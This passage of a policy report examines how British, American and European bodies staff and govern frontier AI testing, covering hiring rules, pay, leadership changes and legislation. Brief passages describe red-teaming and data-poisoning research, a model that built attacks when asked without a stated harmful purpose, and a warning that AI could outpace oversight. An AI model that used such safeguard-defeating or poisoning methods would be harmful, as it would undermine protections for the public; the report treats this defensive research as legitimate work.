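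Oliver Ilott, a career official who had led the prime minister's domestic private office, became the taskforce's director, so the academics did not have to run the organization. He knew how to recruit and get decisions made in government, which a visiting professor would have had to learn. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had also obtained promises from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI of access to their models.

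### From loans to fixed-term contracts

The government relaunched the taskforce as the AI Safety Institute at the November summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute says it had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024. That month it announced plans to open an office in San Francisco to reach more candidates. By June 2026 it had about 200 staff, more than half of them technical.

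Many of the new staff came from companies. Geoffrey Irving, who became chief scientist, had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. Some leaders still came from universities, including Chris Summerfield of Oxford, who later became a research director.

British law normally requires departments to hire civil servants through fair and open competition, which is slow. AI specialists are used to starting a job about a week after they apply. In 2024 the institute took this problem to the Civil Service Commission, which enforces the law and can allow exceptions. The commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the resulting "class approval", which let the institute fill a small number of posts of an agreed type without asking permission for each person. In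 return, the institute put candidates through several technical and behavioral interviews and reported regularly on whom it had hired. The commission then raised the institute's allowance and later offered similar approvals to other organizations.

Such exceptions are uncommon, accounting for about 7 percent of the 98,328 people who joined the civil service in 2023–24 (Civil Service Commission, 2024). These appointments are also usually temporary, and below the senior grades most can last no more than two years. The legal route that sped up hiring therefore also limited how long many of the jobs could last.

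There seems to be no public breakdown of how many of the institute's staff are seconded, jointly appointed, fixed-term or permanent. The best evidence is a list of senior appointments, the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025). Pay Band 2 is the rank of director, but the list also includes specialists on an equivalent salary. It names 33 people for April to September 2025, 15 of whom joined the institute on temporary appointments approved for 24 months. They included software engineers, researchers, the head of testing and the chief information security officer. The other 18 joined other government programs, all on secondment.

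The list shows that the institute hired many of its best-paid specialists for two years at a time. It does not show that all the institute's staff are temporary, or that it has no secondees, because it omits people who won their jobs in open competition, most lower-paid staff, and anyone whose name the government withheld. A year earlier, DSIT said in its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request that many of the department's recent exceptions were short-term technical hires for the institute.

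If all 100 technical staff were on two-year contracts and left when their contracts ended, the institute would have to replace 50 a year. The real number is probably much lower, because some staff will have permanent posts and others may be able to extend their contracts or compete for permanent posts. The first approvals on the 2025 list run out in spring 2027.

### Pay, computers and unreleased models

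The institute pays its researchers outside the framework that covers most government technologists, adding a technical allowance to a much lower base salary. The table gives the rates from *Misuse Red Team*, an institute job advertisement that closed in September 2026.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
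| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The institute also pays a pension contribution of 28.97 percent, but only on the base salary. At the top level this adds about £21,600. Secondees may have different benefits.

Non-technical staff earn much less than technical staff. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Strategy Lead* advertisement offered £54,415, less than the lowest technical level. The institute's June advertisement for a new head, *Director AISI*, gave a range of £100,000 to £162,500, so a senior researcher could earn more than a director who started at the bottom of that range. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government even though the private sector pays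 more.

The AI Security Institute says it has a budget of £66 million a year and priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Technical salaries probably take up only a modest part of the budget. If 100 researchers earned £110,000 each, in the middle of the range for level 5, their pay and pensions would cost about £12.8 million, or a fifth of the budget. The rest has to cover about 100 other staff and costs such as grants. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). How much this adds each year depends on how many years it covers.

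The institute can also offer work that is hard to find in a university. Its researchers test models that the public cannot yet use, and they do not have to serve a company's product plans. It advertises "opportunities to publish," which matter to anyone who hopes to return to a university. These are not the same as a right to publish, and the CFTC's visiting economists lost similar opportunities after a company complained.

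The AI Security Institute recruits from almost every country for technical jobs and sponsors visas, which helps in a field where so many new doctorates go to people studying abroad. Security vetting limits what some of these recruits can do. The institute warns applicants that the two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who arrives from abroad on a two-year contract could finish it before qualifying for any clearance, but not every job requires one, so the institute can still employ them on less sensitive work.

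### What the staff have produced

The institute was testing models before release by February 2024, about eight months after Hogarth arrived. In November and December 2024, it and its US counterpart published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report, citing DSIT's annual accounts, that the institute's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. The count does not show how serious they were, but it suggests that vendors were getting information they had not found themselves, which is the main reason for a company to cooperate.

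One team, the Misuse Red Team, attacks the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping criminals. Its researchers write programs that search automatically for inputs that defeat those safeguards. They also study data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in a model's training data to give it a hidden flaw. The team sends its findings to Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and to British officials and other governments. It has published research on several of these attacks, so outside scientists can judge some of its methods.

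In December 2025 the institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of its evaluations. By comparing results across models and over time, the institute could estimate how quickly a danger was growing, which a single pre-release test of one model cannot show. The institute found that AI had surpassed the baselines set by human experts in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Beating a baseline does not show that a model could do a specialist's whole job, because a test leaves out much of what a laboratory scientist or hacker does.

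The institute has also measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the vendor. The gap matters because a vendor can monitor customers and cut off a dangerous one, but nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Through most of 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind on cybersecurity tasks. The institute now estimates the gap at four to seven months.

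If a closed model first manages a certain kind of attack in January, an open-weight model would match it between July and November on the earlier estimate, or between May and August on the newer one. Officials can use the estimated delay to decide how quickly hospitals or power companies need to improve their defenses.

The estimate assumes that the institute tested open-weight and closed models equally hard. If its testers were better at drawing out what closed models can do, the gap would look wider than it is. Criminals can also give an open-weight model extra training, which may make it more dangerous than the version the institute tested. Producing even an imperfect estimate like this takes a team that can run similar tests on many models for years, which would be difficult for professors who visited one at a time.

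The institute's software may remain in use after all its current staff have left. In April 2024 the institute released Inspect, its framework for building and running evaluations, as open source. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it, including in the US. New employees can learn a tool that others already use, and the tests remain available when their authors leave. Because the code is public, outsiders can also find mistakes in it.

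Universities also contribute without lending staff. The institute's Alignment Project has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 research teams around the world to study how to make AI systems behave as people intend. A research grant lets a professor stay at their university, but it doesn't bring their expertise into the institute.

On November 29, 2026, the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the risk that companies would use AI to build better AI with little human involvement. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The directors warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them," but added that they were highly uncertain. Burnham then had the letter published. In 1966 the US Atomic Energy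 Commission had persuaded its safety committee not to send a similarly blunt letter. The British directors got a better response, but the prime minister still decided whether to publish.

### Access depends on the companies

The institute cannot require a company to hand over a model, so it tests what vendors agree to share. Giving it that power would need legislation. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether the government would give the institute binding regulatory functions, the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* records the exchange.

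In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked vendors to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The vendors restored access after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that the institute could no longer assume it would keep its privileged position, and should do more work that does not depend on early access. They suggested setting requirements for private testing companies and researching ways to identify and trace AI agents. They also warned against overstretching the technical staff, whom they considered the institute's most important asset.

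The seventeen-day interruption was long for this kind of work, since the institute plans on one to two weeks for a light round of automated tests. A longer one would make it harder to keep researchers who came for the early access. Hiring better people would not have helped, because the dispute was between a foreign government and foreign companies.

The institute also cannot stop a company from releasing a model that does badly in its tests. It gives the company its findings, and the company decides. On November 30, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out four principles for an international agreement, including that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. But Burnham asked the companies to cooperate and did not announce a law requiring it. He suggested to the committee that such experts might work inside the companies.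 They would see more there but would depend on the companies for daily cooperation.

Companies can also limit what the public learns from a test. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published about the company's use of AI in its safety work. Byrne did not name the evaluator. Any tester who relies on voluntary access has a reason to accept such redactions.

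### Testing a former employer's models

Some of the institute's technical leaders used to work for the companies whose models it tests. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving says he had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before taking his first government job. Such people know how a company trains and tests a model, and what it might leave out of a report. They may also be friends with the people whose work they judge.

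The Misuse Red Team names three companies with which it shares findings. Irving used to work for two of them, so if the institute had barred him from work on his former employers, he could have dealt with only one.

The taskforce adopted DSIT's ordinary conflict-of-interest policy. Its staff were subject to the standard business appointment rules, under which a department can impose a waiting period or other conditions on an official's next job. Hogarth's report did not mention a special rule for researchers who test a former employer's models. The rules on leaving could matter just as much, because a researcher near the end of a two-year contract may hope for a job at a company whose models they test. DSIT publishes the conditions it sets for senior leavers, so outsiders can check those cases, but not those of junior researchers, who may do much of the testing.

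Similar ties existed from the beginning. Paul Christiano, a member of the first advisory board, had previously run a team at OpenAI and co-founded the Alignment Research Center, whose testing arm, ARC Evals, was one of the taskforce's partners. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the cybersecurity work for another partner, had directed a safety evaluation while at OpenAI. In 2023 few people had tested a frontier model, so excluding everyone with a company connection would have left the taskforce with very little experience.

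The government has also accepted help from vendors. The October 2026 package includes a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will receive up to £200 million in credits to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The institute does not receive these credits, but if the government depends on the two companies for the lab, it may find it harder to publish the institute's unwelcome results about them.

There is no public example of the institute changing a result to please a company, but one would be hard to find because most of the evidence belongs to the vendor or the government. The institute's best protections are probably that it publishes its methods and that several people with different former employers can examine the same result.

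### Departures and changes of government

The institute does not seem to publish a turnover rate, but many of its early leaders have left. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reports that Rajkumar left in August 2024. By November 2026 the institute's careers page described Gal and Irving as former leaders. Leung gave up her full-time post at the end of September for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

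The institute has also changed directors. Ilott moved up to a senior AI job in DSIT in 2025, and Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, replaced him as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. In August 2026 Henry de Zoete, a government adviser on AI who had helped set up the institute, became director. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Nate Burnikell joined him as chief strategy officer. Three of the five leaders listed on an older page of the institute's website had therefore left those posts within about a year.

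Testing continued after Gal left, so the institute did not depend on the professor it had borrowed to start the work. It is too early to say how well the institute will work without Irving and Leung, who built much of the research program. The government expects a new director to stay at least three years, although this is not binding. Approval for many senior technical staff lasts only two years.

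Some of the departing leaders' knowledge stayed in government. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reports that Ilott now leads a new AI Taskforce in the prime minister's department and that Leung advises it on security. Officials who know how to interpret evaluations can therefore help ministers act on them. Several of the earlier US cases lacked this connection between technical staff and senior officials.

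The institute has also survived political change better than most of the American bodies. Sunak's Conservative government founded it, and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. Burnham, a later Labour prime minister, publicly credited Sunak with creating it, and Burnham's government increased its funding.

Ministers have nevertheless changed the institute's direction. In February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records his emphasis on protecting national security. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticized a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a government turn toward using frontier AI in defense, and warned that weaknesses in these models could endanger national security. The institute still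 studies AI's influence on people and its effects on society, so it has kept the broader agenda that Siddarth and Huang had come to work on. But because it is part of a government department, ministers can redirect it without asking Parliament to change a law.

### Academics in policy teams

The British government has continued to borrow professors for other work. Its Expert Exchange places academics in policy teams to advise officials on their subjects. A similar Foreign Office program connects staff with experts so that their strategies and research spending reflect current evidence. Four professors began two-year secondments at the Foreign Office as senior research fellows in July 2025, according to the Civil Service Commission's list.

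Advising on strategy suits a university loan better than testing models does. A professor can do it without a supercomputer or an unreleased model, and can return to their university when the strategy is finished. Officials remain responsible for the policy throughout. Testing requires someone at the institute to keep the software working and be ready when the next model arrives, which is probably why the institute moved from loans to employment as its work became routine.

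Secondments do not guarantee independence from industry either. The same list includes 12 lawyers whom the UK's Competition and Markets Authority borrowed from law firms for five to eight months. Such firms often represent companies that the authority investigates, and the lawyers can return to their firms afterwards. The US does not allow law firms to lend staff under the IPA because they are for-profit businesses.

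## The US federal center that tests AI models

Most of the leading AI companies are American, but the US government's testing center is much smaller than the UK AI Security Institute. The US center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Companies share their models with the center voluntarily, and it cannot stop a release. In 2026 the center had three heads in four months, and administration officials told it to pause its public reports.

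### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the renamed center as friendlier to innovation. Technology trade groups welcomed the change, but CIO Dive reported concern that staff departures and proposed budget cuts had weakened the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

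By September 30, 2026, the center's website used a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

The center's daily work changed little when it was renamed. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, cites two people familiar with the center who said that it was still testing models and doing research as it had under Biden. Its official purpose, however, shifted toward helping American companies compete. A slide presentation by NIST (2026) listed five focus areas, three on the adoption of American AI or competition with China and two on security. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also lists opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments among the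 center's jobs. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double role, promoting and regulating nuclear power, although the center does not regulate anyone.

### Looking for staff

In December 2025 the center publicly asked AI experts to get in touch. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* listed federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits as examples of ways to take part. The center wanted software engineers, AI researchers, biologists, cybersecurity specialists and people who knew how to measure AI systems in real use. The call did not specify how long guest researchers would stay, who would pay, or what they could publish.

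The center was also hiring a research scientist. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* listed a salary of $120,579 to $195,200. The notice is dated December 19, and applications closed ten days later. A full professor of computing would probably earn more at a university over twelve months, but the salary would be competitive for an assistant professor.

The center can employ only US citizens, which excludes about half of new computer science PhDs from American universities. The UK institute recruits from almost every country. The US rule covers employment, so it may not apply to guest researchers, but they could still have trouble getting access to sensitive work.

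By the end of September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams, none of which was hiring. The only route it still advertised for researchers was the National Research Council (NRC) Research Associateship Program, which places scientists in federal laboratories for limited periods. Only one team, Applied Systems, took part, and it accepted applications twice a year.

The center does not seem to publish its headcount. The Institute for Law & AI put the center's permanent staff at slightly more than 20. Transformer reported that the UK institute had more than three times as many people as the American center. The UK institute had about 200 staff in June 2026, so the American center probably had fewer than 67.

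There is also no public breakdown of how many staff came from universities or under which arrangement. The people named in news reports mostly came by other routes. Paul Christiano, who leads the center's work on AI safety, previously led a team at OpenAI and advised the UK's taskforce in 2023. Arvind Raman, the acting head since July 2026, is a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, but he joined the government as the director of NIST. Public records therefore do not show whether the December call brought in any academics.

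### What the center found about a Chinese model

On July 17, 2026, NIST (2026) released the center's evaluation of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released that June, but trailed the best American models.

The testers downloaded Z.ai's model and ran it on rented servers instead of using the company's service. To check that they had set it up correctly, they reproduced two of the company's published scores. They tested several American models with the vendors' outer layer of safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

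The table shows five of the nine ability tests, with scores as percentages.

| Test | Task | Who built it | GLM-5.2 | Best US model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks | Carnegie Mellon researchers | 21.4 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | Solve hacking challenges | The center, using an Arizona State University platform | 39.3 | 70.5 |
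| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | The center | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix real software faults | OpenAI | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | New York University researchers | 91.4 | 95.5 |

To combine tests of different difficulty, the center used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. On the resulting scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91 percent of the time. GLM-5.2's overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. In cybersecurity it was about four months behind. That is consistent with the UK institute's estimate that open-weight models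 lag by four to seven months.

Z.ai had said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, two Anthropic models. On PortBench, which the center keeps private so that developers cannot train their models on the answers, GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6. A company can report its scores honestly and still make its model look better than it is by choosing public tests that the model has effectively seen before. An independent tester with unpublished tests can detect this.

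The safeguards gave mixed results. The model refused most of the openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build an attack without stating a harmful purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did. The biology test measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right.

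The center can also work quickly. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week later, before the planned release of the model's weights. In one test, the model had to attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability relied on a single test of 41 tasks and was less certain than the estimates for other models.

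Both evaluations used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon that others can also use. The university's researchers contributed to federal testing without joining the center.

### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center. On April 23 Mitchell reported in The Daily Signal that the department had replaced Burns while he was still completing the paperwork. A department official gave no reason beyond a decision to move in a different direction.

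Mitchell pointed out that Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk. Later accounts blamed this dispute more directly. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed Burns out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* gives the same explanation, citing The Hill, and says the White House made the decision. The explanation is plausible, but the government has not confirmed it.

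Under ordinary conflict-of-interest rules, Burns could have sold any shares and stayed out of decisions about Anthropic. Those steps would not have helped if officials objected to the company itself. Many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for one of a few AI companies, and after April they had reason to fear that they could lose a government job over a quarrel between their former employer and the White House. A professor with Anthropic funding might have the same worry.

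Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment was always meant to be temporary, although in April the department had announced him simply as the next director. Raman, who had become NIST's director on June 30, took over as acting head while continuing to run NIST. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the center still had none in November.

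### The pause in public reports

In May 2026 the center signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. Transformer found that the Commerce Department later removed its website section on these agreements and gave no explanation. There is no sign that the agreements ended.

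In June, administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the center to pause public reports of its model reviews while the government put a new executive order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this account to The Wall Street Journal, which relied on unnamed sources. The executive order asked companies to let the government examine their strongest models for up to 30 days before wider release, and some officials thought the order gave a new group the center's existing job.

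Officials worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. This could justify withholding some details, since a report on how a model helped build an attack might also help an attacker. It does not justify withholding every score, because the center had already published useful results without such details.

The pause was only partial, since the evaluations of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appeared in July. But the GLM-5.2 report did not cover political bias or censorship, even though the center's December call had listed foreign political bias among the things it measured. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that examines competition with China, complained about this omission in a letter to Lutnick. He pointed out that the administration's own AI plan had told the center to study whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's views,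 and to publish the results where appropriate. He asked for an explanation by September 1.

By November the center had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The center's home page still showed the GLM-5.2 report as news. Outsiders can judge the quality of the center's work from the summer of 2026, but not of anything it has done since.

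### Reporting to the White House

In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) repeated a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

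The Associated Press reported on November 8 that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP's sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Officially, the center still reports to the director of NIST. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions.

Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would set policy. Cairncross, who would oversee some of the center's leaders, had already helped to stop its reports, which strengthens the critics' case. But the evidence concerns who instructs the center, and there is no known case of officials changing a result.

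Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. It had little influence in the summer. According to Transformer, the center had apparently tested one of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, a few days before the government restricted access to both. Fall also held technical meetings with Anthropic. But the main decisions came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the test results seem to have mattered little. PYMNTS noted that the White House had not named the center among the agencies developing Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws.

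The UK institute's experience suggests that a testing body can have influence and still publish its research. Its chief technology officer also advised the prime minister, and the institute kept publishing. The American center could likewise send its findings to the White House while NIST decided what to publish.

### Money and the House bill

Congress gave the center $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. The Associated Press puts this at about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer reports that the UK institute has almost six times the center's money, but it counts another $5 million a year that the center gets from a two-year government loan.

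The midpoint of the advertised salary range for a research scientist is about $158,000. If benefits add a third, each scientist costs about $210,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for at most 47, with nothing left for computers, laboratories or travel. A group of 20 would cost about $4.2 million.

| Source of money | Amount a year | Period | Scientists it could pay for, with nothing left over |
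|---|---|---|---|
| Current appropriation | $10 million | Fiscal 2024–2026 | 47 |
| Appropriation plus loan | About $15 million | Two years | 71 |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | Fiscal 2027–2032 | 95 |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million, plus fees | Fiscal 2027–2029 | 475 |

The bill furthest along is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would establish the center by law, so that a commerce secretary could not simply abolish it, and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, 2026. The bill would authorize $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

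The bill also lets the commerce secretary appoint up to 15 "critical technical experts" under special hiring rules. That limit would be generous for a staff of about 20 but much tighter if the center grew, because 15 experts would make up less than a sixth of a staff of 95.

Obernolte thought both limits were too low. One of his amendments would have raised the funding to $100 million a year. The other, *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (Obernolte, 2026), would have deleted the sentence setting the cap of 15. He withdrew both, saying that nobody yet knew the right numbers. According to Transformer, a House rule also limited the funding by keeping the bill from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

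More money for the center has support in both parties. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have backed the $100 million amendment, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At a separate House hearing in July, Kratsios agreed that the center needed more resources and said it should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty." The bill does not appear to have reached a vote of the full House, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless it becomes law.

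### What the broader draft says about temporary staff

Obernolte also wrote a much broader discussion draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would authorize $100 million a year for the center and let it charge fees to the largest AI developers. It would not cap expert appointments and would allow pay up to the vice president's salary. It would also delete an existing limit of 15 such appointments in NIST's law.

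The section creating the center does not set up a program for borrowing academics. Its closest provision would require the director to report staff shortages to Congress each year and recommend remedies, which could include "rotations, fellowship programs, and other strategies" for using private-sector expertise. Universities could still lend staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but companies could not, so rotations from industry would need a different legal basis. Those rotations would also bring in people from the firms whose models the center tests. The section requires conflict-of-interest rules for outside auditors but does not mention any for these visitors. A separate part of the draft deals with certifying and auditing temporary fellows.

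The annual report would at least give Congress regular information about the center's staffing, which the public now lacks. Other provisions would help more with the dispute over the center's independence. The director would join White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council, which would give the center formal influence without requiring its staff to report to the White House.

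Under the draft, the center would still need a company's permission to publish anything the company had given it. A visiting professor could publish a new testing method but might need a company's permission to publish the results of using it on that company's model.

The section would also expire three years after becoming law, ending the center's new legal status. That is barely enough time for one visitor to finish a two-year stay and hand over to another. In July Transformer reported that Obernolte and Trahan had not formally introduced the draft, and that most Democrats disliked how far it would override state AI laws. The two sponsors had begun trying to pass parts of it separately.

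### What visiting academics could add

Suppose a statistics professor had answered the December 2025 call and started at the center on April 1, 2026. By the end of July, the center would have had three heads and been ordered to pause its public reports. By the end of September, none of its teams would have been hiring, so the professor would have had little chance to teach their methods to a new colleague. In October, the professor might have learned that senior staff were moving to the White House.

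A visitor in that position could still do useful work on a defined project. The center's December call proposed a technical report on measuring uncertainty in test results, and a statistician could write most of it alone. A biologist could add an accuracy check to the biology test. Permanent staff could keep using the results of either project, and the visitor would not need a say in policy.

The Applied Systems team is probably the best place for such a visitor. It studies how people use AI in real workplaces and checks whether tests measure what they are meant to. Its advertised work included research papers, and a paper on method reveals less about a particular vendor than a report on an unreleased model does. It is also the only team that advertised a research associateship. Before a visitor arrives, the center should still agree in writing on what the visitor may publish, because the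 CFTC's economists lost the ability to publish after they had done their research.

Borrowing experts is a poor way to staff the center's main job, which is testing each new model before release. The UK institute moved from borrowing experts to employing them as this work became routine. NSF could rely on rotating scientists because it had experienced career deputies and hundreds of other program officers. The center has a very small staff and no permanent director. If Kratsios's tours of duty became its main source of staff, most of its knowledge would leave with each group.

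Visiting professors cannot make up for the center's lack of a settled leader or a clear right to publish. They might be harder to pressure than employees because they have a job to return to, but the government can end an IPA assignment at short notice, and a visitor who disagreed with withholding a finding would have no power to publish it.

### Company auditors as another route

The government has also turned to outside auditors. On September 29, 2026, Trump met leaders of the large AI companies, and six developers signed a voluntary safety accord. He then set up a Super Intelligence Force, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the group has no legal authority.

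On December 3 the White House said the six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before they know all the standards they will have to meet. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026).

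Outside auditors can provide far more staff than a center with a $10 million budget, and the government does not have to hire them. But if companies choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors have a reason to be lenient to keep their clients. The government also needs people who can tell a thorough audit from a weak one. The draft Great American AI Act would give that job to the center, which would license auditors, set their conflict-of-interest rules and suspend auditors that broke those rules. In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor what the companies did under the accord.

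Another proposal would use researchers who do not depend on AI companies for funding. The June executive order has the National Security Agency both set the classified standard for dangerous cyber abilities and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that federally funded research centers check this work, including two run by universities, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centers' contracts restrict outside work, and they already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The extra check would take time, and the order gives the government at most 30 days with a model before the company releases it to selected partners.

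## Expert panels and university-hosted AI institutes

The UK and US testing bodies mostly employ their own testers, but governments can also use academics without moving them into official posts. The European Union has a part-time panel of 60 experts who advise the officials enforcing its AI law. Singapore has made a university research center its national AI safety institute, and Canada funds much of its safety research through a nonprofit.

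### Choosing sixty experts

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. The European Commission's AI Office enforces those duties, and Article 68 of the Act gives it a scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. The panel can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, so a university cannot send a substitute. Each EU country, as well as Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, should have between one and three members if it has a qualified applicant. Nationals of these countries must make up at least four-fifths of the panel.

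The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required candidates to have a doctorate or equivalent experience and to show expertise in at least one listed field, such as model evaluation, cyberattacks or measuring the computing power used in training. Hundreds of people applied, far more than had applied to be the Commission's chief competition economist, according to Zenner's *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025).

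Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, thought the national quotas would keep out better candidates. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert on the most advanced models. He wanted the Commission to use the exceptions in its rules and choose people who had tested such models, including researchers in their twenties and thirties.

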